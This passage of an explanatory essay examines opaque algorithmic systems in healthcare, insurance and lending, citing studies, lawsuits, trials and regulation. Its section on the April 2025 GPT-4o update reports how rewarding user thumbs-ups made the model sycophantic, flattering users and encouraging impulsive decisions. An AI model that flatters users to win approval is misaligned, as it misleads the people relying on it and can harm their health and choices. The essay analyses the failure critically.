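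Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. This version uses many small decision trees in place of one formula, so it is harder to read. It also uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. For scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

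So the version that is harder to interpret gives better warnings. It still produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours, and this study did not measure whether it saves lives. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, when the newer version was already available.

### Cost in place of illness

The problem with another American health tool was that it did what its developers had trained it to do. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial scores to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these scores at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors decided about those between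 the 55th and the 97th. The same software covers about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

The score predicts how much a patient's care will cost, based on the previous year's insurance claims. Cost looks like a sensible proxy for illness because it generally rises with illness and insurers already record it, but it also depends on how much care people get. In the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (an average of 1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). A model that predicts those costs correctly will tend to rank a Black patient below a White patient who is equally ill.

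Obermeyer and colleagues put this into a formula. Write *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome. The score is unbiased with respect to *Y* if, at every value of *R*,

average *Y* of White patients with score *R* = average *Y* of Black patients with score *R*

Whether the score appears equally accurate for Black and White patients depends on the outcome used to test it. It predicted costs accurately, so a developer who tested it only against costs would have found little to worry about. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8.

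Researchers who study commercial algorithms can usually only compare inputs with outputs. Here they had the scores, the data behind them, the quantity the developer had trained the model to predict, and the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore compare cost and illness for the same people without working out what any parameter meant.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate did not come from a trial. If the programme kept the same number of places, many healthier White patients would lose theirs, which gives an idea of how many places had gone to people with less need.

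The developer knew that the system predicted cost. The buyers could have discovered the consequence too, because hospitals have their patients' medical records as well as their bills. Secrecy kept outside researchers away from such tools, but insiders had not compared the records with the bills. An explanation of a single score would hardly have prompted them to do so, because it would have accurately listed earlier bills and hospital visits, which a doctor would have found reasonable.

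Nobody has documented that commercial pressure led to the choice of cost, though it is easy to presume because cost is convenient to measure and insurers want to know it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that non-profit hospitals and government agencies use the same approach, so the pursuit of profit can't be the whole explanation.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first account of the mistake, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) quotes this account in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and calls it relatively thin. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to release the update.

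OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.9 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.95. Let *w* be the weight on the users' ratings:

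reward = (1 − *w*) × primary rating + *w* × users' rating

When the weight *w* is 0.2, the candid answer beats the flattering one by 0.82 to 0.75. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74. The switch comes at about 0.31, with training pushing the model toward candid answers below that weight and toward flattering ones above it. A team that raised the weight in small steps might see no change at first and then quite a large one.

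OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company could say only that each "may have played a part" when combined. OpenAI had all the parameters and the whole training record but still could not immediately say how much each change had contributed, so this opacity came from complexity.

OpenAI didn't need to know that to detect the flattery, however. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users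 who got the new version seemed to like it. But training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a test that counted them was likely to favour the same flaw.

Some expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour by talking to it, said it felt slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

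OpenAI withdrew the new version quickly. It watched the early reactions for two days, and on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. This supports the argument that a company can reasonably release sooner when it can easily undo a release. But restoring an old model does not undo what somebody did on the new one's advice, and OpenAI listed mental health and risky behaviour among its concerns.

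Neither account mentions a rival or a deadline. The Financial Times had reported that same month that OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests, but nothing in the company's account connects those cuts to this release, so the role of commercial pressure is only presumed here. OpenAI is the only source for how it made the decision. It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

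### A forecast of recovery and a refusal to pay

In the United States, private Medicare Advantage plans provide government health insurance, mainly to older people. After a hospital stay, a member may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan decides how long to keep paying. In 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, in place of doctors to refuse coverage. UnitedHealth denies this.

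UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's tool, nH Predict. It estimates, from past experience, how much a patient will recover, how long the stay will last and what help the patient will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) use these estimates to plan the patient's discharge and to help set when they check whether the patient still qualifies. Coordinators may approve further care but not refuse it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who, according to the company, decide without relying on nH Predict.

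Even if all of that is true, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. It helps set the date of the next check on a patient's case, and a doctor can end payment only after such a check. UnitedHealth says the coordinator makes the final decision on the date. A forecast based on similar patients predicts how long people stay, which may differ from how long they need to stay. If some earlier patients had to leave too soon, the tool could treat their short stays as normal. Nobody outside the company has the data to find out whether this has happened.

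InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* summarises a more serious claim by STAT, that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. A coordinator with that target would have had a strong reason to follow the forecast, even if she was formally free to ignore it. This is a journalist's account of internal documents, and no court has ruled on it.

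*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures as well as its software, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

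The court had dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the contract claims because the plan's documents contained a promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The 2026 order that made the company open its policies and staff records also covers documents on whether the designers meant nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions and how much money UnitedHealth expected to save by buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code because the judge was not persuaded that they mattered to the contract claims.

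That distinction makes sense because the plaintiffs need to show who made the decisions. They might be able to do that with emails, targets and training manuals, but not with even a complete explanation of how the tool forecasts a stay. But the case may end without anyone outside the company learning whether the forecasts were any good. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

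The code for nH Predict is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is also too complex to understand. The wish to save money is on record, since UnitedHealth wrote in its filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs and that reviews of this kind help do that. The plaintiffs still have to prove that this wish led staff to put a forecast above a patient's needs.

### What would have exposed each fault

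| System | What it relied on | Who could have known | What hid it | Commercial pressure | What would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis | Epic, and any hospital that tested it | Secrecy towards outsiders | Payments for adoption reported; pressure to release early presumed | A test on scores from before treatment |
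| Health-cost score | Past insurance claims, used to predict cost | The developer, and buyers with medical records | Secrecy towards outsiders | Presumed | Disclosure of what it predicts, and a test against illness |
| GPT-4o update | Features of answers that users rated highly | OpenAI | Complexity, and no test for sycophancy | Presumed | A test for sycophancy, or more weight on the testers' doubts |
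| nH Predict | Outcomes of earlier patients; its role in denials is an allegation | UnitedHealth and naviHealth | Secrecy | Aim of controlling costs documented; effect on denials alleged | Disclosure of how staff used the forecasts |

Nobody needed to decipher a neural network to find these faults. Better tests would have been enough for the sepsis model and the GPT-4o update. The health-cost score had to be tested against patients' illness, and outsiders could design that test only once they knew what the score predicted. For nH Predict, the first step is to disclose what the staff did.

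An explanation might have helped most with the sepsis model. If each alert had listed its main reasons, a doctor who saw her own antibiotic order at the top might have realised that the alert was based on her own decision. She might instead have taken it as confirmation, as the data scientists did with the jump in income at age 38. An explanation of how GPT-4o produced one flattering answer would have done little for a team that had not yet noticed the flattery.

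The insurance case differs because a patient needs to know why a request was refused in order to contest the refusal, even if the tool had passed every test and its forecast in her case was accurate. UnitedHealth's plan documents promise members a written statement of the reason.

These four cases are also a biased sample of what can go wrong, because they came to light only when someone could run a test, had access to the data or could go to court. If a large network contains a harmful pattern that nobody has thought to test for, there may be no study or lawsuit, and the harm to patients will look like bad luck. The asthma rule could have gone unnoticed in the same way if the pneumonia team had trained only neural networks.

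## Whether a tested but unexplained system should be used

Nobody can yet prove that a large network is free of dangerous patterns, so a hospital that insisted on such proof couldn't use one. Hospitals don't require similar proof for drugs. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers found, in 1971, that it stops the body making certain chemicals involved in pain, and researchers didn't work out the details until 1995. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and they still aren't sure why it works. If good test results can justify using a drug before anyone understands it, perhaps they can justify using a model too.

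### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London set out this argument in 2019. People are right to trust an engineer who can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers have a nearly complete theory of loads and materials. London thinks medicine mostly lacks theories that good. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would leave less cancer behind, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting the disease and dying at higher rates.

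In both cases a sensible explanation led doctors towards harm, and a trial corrected them. London calls the habit of always preferring simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He concludes that when nobody understands the causes of a disease well, accuracy matters more than explanation, because a less accurate model misses more illness.

He doesn't think accuracy is enough to justify using a model. He wants regulators to approve each model for particular decisions, as they approve drugs for particular illnesses, after a trial that compares it with current care. Hospitals should then keep checking it. He defends the model that treated asthma as a sign of safety, since it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. He is right, but somebody has to notice that the two uses differ, and the pneumonia team noticed because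 the pattern was written out in plain words in one of its models.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that you can reasonably believe the result of a process you can't follow if you have good grounds to think the process is reliable. For a medical model, those grounds include checks on the software, tests of its predictions, its record in use and the judgement of experts. But a process is reliable only for some range of cases. The X-ray networks that recognised the hospital were quite reliable at the hospitals whose images they were trained on. Durán and Jongsma also say that a trustworthy prediction isn't enough on its own for a doctor to decide what to do.

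*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions an argument by Zerilli and colleagues (2019) that critics may be applying a double standard when they demand explanations from machines, because people often can't explain their own decisions. London makes a similar argument about doctors. A doctor who adjusts treatment for an elderly patient with three illnesses relies on associations that nobody can inspect, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on.

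### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers have run the kind of trial that London asks for. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the program marked suspicious spots for them.

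*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. The main result required two years of follow-up because it concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that result.

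| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the program's help, radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings. They called back 772 women who turned out not to have cancer, compared with 765 in the other group, so they didn't find the extra cancers by raising more false alarms. The differences in cancers found and workload are far too large to be due to chance.

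The evidence that AI reduced interval cancers is weak. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. The researchers had set out to show only that reading with AI was not more than 20% worse. Their data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the program narrowly met that standard. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the trial was too small to show that AI was better on this measure.

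It is also unclear how much the extra detections help. Two random groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, which leaves 65 extra. Luck may account for some of these. The rest were presumably either cancers that a later screening would have found, so the women gained time, or cancers that would never have caused trouble and didn't need treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a cancer that would never have caused trouble may also be small when a radiologist finds it, so later screening rounds should help show which explanation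 is right.

The trial didn't require anyone to know how Transpara arrives at a score. Radiologists could look at the spots it marked, and further tests showed whether a woman who was called back had cancer. Leaving a low-scoring examination to a single reader was riskier, because the program's errors were hardest to see there. The count of interval cancers measures the harm from that step.

However, the MASAI researchers tested the program under rather favourable conditions. According to ecancer, the trial involved one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and radiologists with at least moderate experience. The researchers also didn't record race or ethnicity. Neural networks can predict a woman's race from her mammogram, so a program could in principle work less well for one group, and MASAI could not have revealed this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer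 detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany, where radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI. That is encouraging, but the radiologists chose when to use the program, so the women screened with it may have differed from those screened without it.

### Does a readable model predict worse?

London assumes that a hospital has to give up accuracy to get a model it can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in the same year. She argues that high-stakes decisions such as parole should use models that people can read from the outset, and that this often doesn't reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts have used.

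Underspecification also supports her view. The more models fit the same data about equally well, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This makes a readable model worth looking for but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Rudin criticizes programs that explain an opaque model afterwards. If such an explanation matched the model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation and throw the model away. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call these explanations "fool's gold". They argue that an applicant can't use one to plan, because other explanations would fit the same decision equally well. They also argue that it doesn't give her the actual reason, which anyone would need to judge whether the decision deserves blame. This partly supports London's position, since a rule that demanded such explanations would reduce accuracy or take effort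 and provide very little benefit. However, Babic and Cohen don't recommend unexplained models; they want people to consider readable ones and to admit openly that these are sometimes less accurate.

How often readable models are less accurate than opaque ones depends on the data. Caruana and colleagues' readable model predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as the more opaque methods they tried, but Breiman's forest of decision trees made far fewer mistakes recognizing letters of the alphabet than a single tree did. Epic's second sepsis model, which was less readable than its first, also performed better, though the added complexity may not be the reason, since Epic had also changed its definition of sepsis. Theodoros Evgeniou, a business-school professor who has written with Babic and Cohen, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that opaque models gain little accuracy on simpler data sets but a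 good deal on some others, especially medical images.

That pattern makes sense, because "two missed payments" already means something to a person, while the brightness of one pixel does not. But Rudin and her colleagues have built image recognisers that explain a label by showing similar patches from earlier pictures. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, though none of these systems has been tested in a trial like MASAI.

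Bell and colleagues (2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, though both sides assume there is one. In two public-policy settings, they measured how accurate various models were and how well people understood them, for example whether a person could anticipate a model's output or name its most important input. People understood the opaque models about as well as the supposedly readable ones, and extra information sometimes confused them.

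The result fits the apartment experiments, in which a visible formula distracted people from an absurd prediction. But it doesn't refute Rudin, because a prisoner's lawyer with a week to study three rules can establish exactly why the board refused parole, even if most people would misread the rules at a glance.

### How far a model resembles a drug

MASAI shows that a model can go through the same kind of trial as a drug. But an aspirin tablet made today contains the same substance as one made in 1950, whereas a model can be updated before its trial results are published. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main results appeared.

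*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions before and after the update on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. The newer version did better overall. It gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642. For the 200 interval cancers, the number with the highest score hardly changed, from 90 to 89.

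But the two versions didn't give the highest score to the same cancers. Of those 200, 23 rose to the highest score and 24 dropped below it. In 20 of the 24, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal, so a warning from the old version might have been the only one. A hospital that installs the update probably gets a better program, but not the one whose effect on patients MASAI measured. Other companies update their programs even more often. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that if a developer retrains a system every few weeks, nobody may finish reviewing one version before the next replaces it.

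A drug also acts on much the same human body from one decade to the next, while a model has to work with new machines and new habits. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google program in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 examinations from 2015 and 2016, the program caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist caught 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared only later.

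The researchers then ran the program at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used images from 2016 to set its threshold for calling a woman back. At one screening service the program would have called back 11.3% of women, while the first radiologist called back 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The program ranked cancers above normal images as well as before (an AUC of 0.98), but the old threshold no longer suited the new images. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, which lowered the program's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

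*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a more extreme case from another British programme. With the vendor's own threshold, the AI would have called back 48.3% of women. Local adjustment cut the rate to 13%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. An engineer could have installed that upgrade without knowing it would affect the AI.

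People can also learn what a model responds to and change their behaviour. Antibiotics have a similar problem, because bacteria adapt to them, but headaches don't adapt to aspirin. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole. Researchers have fooled programs that judge skin lesions in a similar way. Zittrain suggests that somebody might do this for money, since an insurer pays for treatment only if the lesion looks dangerous. A trial among patients and doctors who have no reason to cheat would not measure that risk.

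Many models have no single use to test. Transpara reads mammograms, but a company may sell one language model to hospitals, banks and schools, where people will find more uses for it. London's proposal to approve a model for particular decisions works well for Transpara. A chatbot would need a separate trial for each important use, and a new version might need all of those trials again.

The remaining safeguard is to monitor the system once it is in use. Regulators don't expect a trial to reveal every danger of a drug, because rare harms show up only after many people have taken it. Finding those harms can be slow. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before they connected it, around 1980, with Reye's syndrome, a rare, sometimes fatal illness.

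How quickly a screening program detects an error depends on the type of error. Kelly and colleagues noticed the excess of recalls within two weeks. But suppose a service screens 50,000 women a year and an update raises interval cancers from 1.6 to 2 per 1,000. The service would see about 100 such cancers from one year's screening instead of 80. Chance alone moves a count like that by about nine either way, so the increase would barely stand out from chance variation. Since interval cancers take up to two years to appear, the full count would arrive three years after the update, when the service would probably be running another version.

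### When unexplained systems interact

Zittrain accepts that it would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. He worries about large numbers of such drugs. A patient who takes ten drugs has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. With twenty drugs there are more than a million combinations. Nobody can run that many trials, so doctors discover many bad interactions only once the drugs are on the market.

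He expects the same from models, because one system's output becomes another's input. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that a used book about flies was on sale on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The rival set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's, presumably because it didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

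The example shows why opacity makes such accidents harder to sort out, though not that opacity causes them, since each seller's rule was a single multiplication. Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might have seen that something was wrong without knowing which one to change, or how.

Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another company. When that company retrains its model, the scores shift, and so do the bank's decisions, even though the bank has changed nothing. Each model may have passed its own test, but nobody tested the two together after the change, and the bank may not know the other model changed. Zittrain recommends keeping a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers, which would at least show which systems depend on one another.

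### Reasons owed to the person refused

A patient who takes aspirin for a headache has the same goal as her doctor, can tell whether the drug worked, and can stop taking it. A bank, by contrast, uses a model for its own purposes, and a loan applicant can't decline to be scored if she wants the loan. If the bank refuses her and she thinks it made a mistake, she needs to know what the decision was based on in order to object.

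Her claim to reasons rests partly on respect, but reasons also help people get mistakes corrected. Suppose that in a test on old records, an opaque model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 50. If the bank using the readable model tells people why they were refused, one applicant might see that the reason was a debt belonging to someone with the same name, and get it corrected. If more than 10 of the 50 get such errors corrected, that bank ends up with fewer wrong refusals. Applicants refused by the opaque model could still ask for their files, but they wouldn't know which of several hundred entries to check.

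The double-standard argument is harder to make about lending than about medicine. A loan officer may well misreport her reasons, but an applicant can question her, ask a colleague to review the decision, or compare what she told two customers. If she follows a foolish rule, it harms only her own customers, whereas a model applies the same rule at every bank that buys it, so an applicant who tries another bank may face it again. It seems fair to ask for better reasons when one mistake can affect so many people.

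With parole, as with loans, a wrong refusal usually stays hidden. A new crime by a released prisoner can come to light, but nobody can see whether someone kept in prison would have reoffended. A model could therefore be far too harsh and its record would still look good. A lender could measure such errors by granting loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but it is hard to imagine a parole board doing the same with prisoners.

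### Where the two sides part

London and Rudin could both accept an opaque model for reading mammograms. London asks for a trial of one defined use, and MASAI was such a trial. Rudin objects to opaque models mainly where a readable one would work as well, and nobody has shown that one would for this task. They could probably also agree not to use the secret score in parole decisions. The causes of reoffending are as poorly understood as those of many diseases, but a trial of the kind London wants would be very difficult, and a few rules appear to predict reoffending about as well as the score does.

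High stakes alone don't settle whether to use an unexplained system, because the more deadly a disease is, the worse it is to rely on a hidden fault and the worse it is to give up a more accurate test. How soon anyone would notice the fault matters more. A screening service can reasonably rely on the evidence from MASAI if it keeps one version of the software, fixes the threshold for particular machines and watches the recall rate, but much less so if it accepts every update automatically. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, and describes the technical work as little more than connecting the software to existing systems. Keeping the evidence valid afterwards may well take more work.

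It also matters whether a person can check the output before anyone acts on it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a strong case against opaque medical systems that act alone, but no equally strong case against all unexplained ones. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives a military example. If a camera system wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, a guard who looks at the video can see that he has no weapon. If the same system is built into a weapon that fires by itself, nobody checks the video first. The guard can catch the error because she has evidence of her own, as a radiologist does when she looks at the mammogram. A loan officer asked to confirm a predicted default, however, has only the file that the model has already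 scored.

The choice is hardest when an opaque model is clearly more accurate and the person affected also has good reason to contest its decision. For example, a model for allocating donor organs might save more lives than any readable rule, but a patient who was passed over could never find out why, and might die. On London's argument, the hospital should use the model because a less accurate rule would let more patients die. Someone who thinks people are owed reasons for decisions about their lives could accept all the trial results and still oppose using it.

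## Rules and agreements that make developers explain or wait

A company that gains by releasing a system early will usually wait only if someone changes its incentives. Lawmakers can penalize companies that cannot explain a decision, or make them pay for more of the harm their systems cause. Rivals can also agree to wait together so that none loses customers by waiting. Most binding rules so far concern explanations, and some of the oldest apply to lending.

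### What a refused applicant can demand

An applicant with one missed payment and one house move scored 0.64 on the small bank's formula. The bank lends only to applicants who score below 0.5, so it refused her.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific, principal reasons. The lender may not simply write that her score did not qualify or that she failed its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a letter gives "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

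The bank could therefore give only "missed payments" and "changes of address" as its reasons. It has to name the house move even if the applicant can't see what moving has to do with repaying a loan. Nobody at the bank has to understand the connection either, so the law doesn't reduce the bank's intellectual debt.

A lender that uses a large neural network may not know which factors to name. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in a circular on complex models that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A year later the Bureau added that a lender can't just tick the nearest reason on the sample form. Circulars only set out how the agency reads the law, and it can withdraw them without asking Congress. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend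 on any circular, because it comes from the statute and the regulation, but it puts little pressure on lenders if nobody enforces it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

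The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The small bank could do that in one sentence, by telling her that without the house move her score would have been 0.43 and she would have got the loan. A bank with a neural network could do it too, since it only has to change one entry and run the model again.

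The conditional Shapley value can attribute part of the refusal to a late fee that the model ignores. This kind of explanation also avoids that error, because removing the fee would not change the refusal. But the bank still chooses which change to report. Without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 0.21 and also got the loan, so a bank embarrassed about counting house moves could mention only the missed payment.

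The EU's AI Act adds two further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring. Under Article 13, the vendor must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits. Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. This second right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It should matter most where an employee has a real say in the refusal, because the GDPR right covers decisions made by machine alone. (The Court does count a credit score as such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it.)

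She will have to wait for both. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 refers to the same class of systems, so she probably can't count on it before December 2027 either.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it might contain for this refusal |
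|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The applicant | "Missed payments; changes of address" |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet* | The applicant, if she asks | Which facts counted and how, for example that she would have got the loan without the house move |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank, from the vendor | What the score predicts, how accurate it is and how to read it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant, if she asks | That a score led to the refusal, and that payments and moves were its main elements |

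These rules raise the cost of using a model that nobody can explain, which should push some lenders towards simpler ones. Other lenders will buy whatever program produces an acceptable letter most cheaply. The letter may not reflect how the model made its decision, and the applicant has no way to check. A regulator could catch the worst cases by changing the factor named in the letter and running the model again, but it would need access to the model, which companies often say is secret.

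### When to open a secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information about automated decisions if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this rule in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then assesses the claim and decides how much the applicant may see.

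Cofone and Strandburg propose a way to decide when officials should require more disclosure. They treat a lender or employer as an agent that makes decisions partly on the public's behalf but has its own interests. It may claim secrecy for good reasons or to hide that it has put those interests first. To tell which, Cofone and Strandburg look at the agent's error profile, meaning how its mistakes divide between types of outcome and between groups of people.

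Here are invented figures for three lenders:

| Lender | Women refused who would have repaid | Men refused who would have repaid | Loans granted to people who then default, as a share of all would-be defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Third | 30% | 30% | 2% |

The first lender's mistakes are spread evenly. The second lender's mistakes harm women far more often than men, and the third avoids defaults by turning away many people who would have repaid. Under the proposal, a strong imbalance of either kind creates a presumption that the lender should disclose more, which the lender can try to rebut. The third lender, for example, might show that one default costs it as much as fifteen good loans earn. If the explanation isn't convincing, the lender has to disclose more, in stages.

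Disclosing error rates is a good first step because the rates reveal neither the formula nor a way to trick it. Cofone and Strandburg also treat uneven rates only as a reason to look further, so regulators can avoid much of the argument over which measure of fairness proves discrimination.

Cofone and Strandburg don't want every audience to get the same information. An applicant needs to know what she could change, the public needs to know how good the decisions are, and a competitor could use the details to copy the product or improve on it. Applicants who learn the criteria might game them, but Cofone and Strandburg count it as gaming only if people get a result they don't deserve. Someone who stops missing payments isn't gaming a credit score, but someone who puts off a house move might be, if the move itself doesn't affect the risk.

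Cofone and Strandburg argue that even a company with an inscrutable model can disclose the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices, ordinarily without harming innovation. Buyers of the health-cost score could have predicted most of the trouble from one such choice, the use of cost as a proxy. But a summary of the design won't explain why one person was refused if the decision depended on an unusual combination of inputs.

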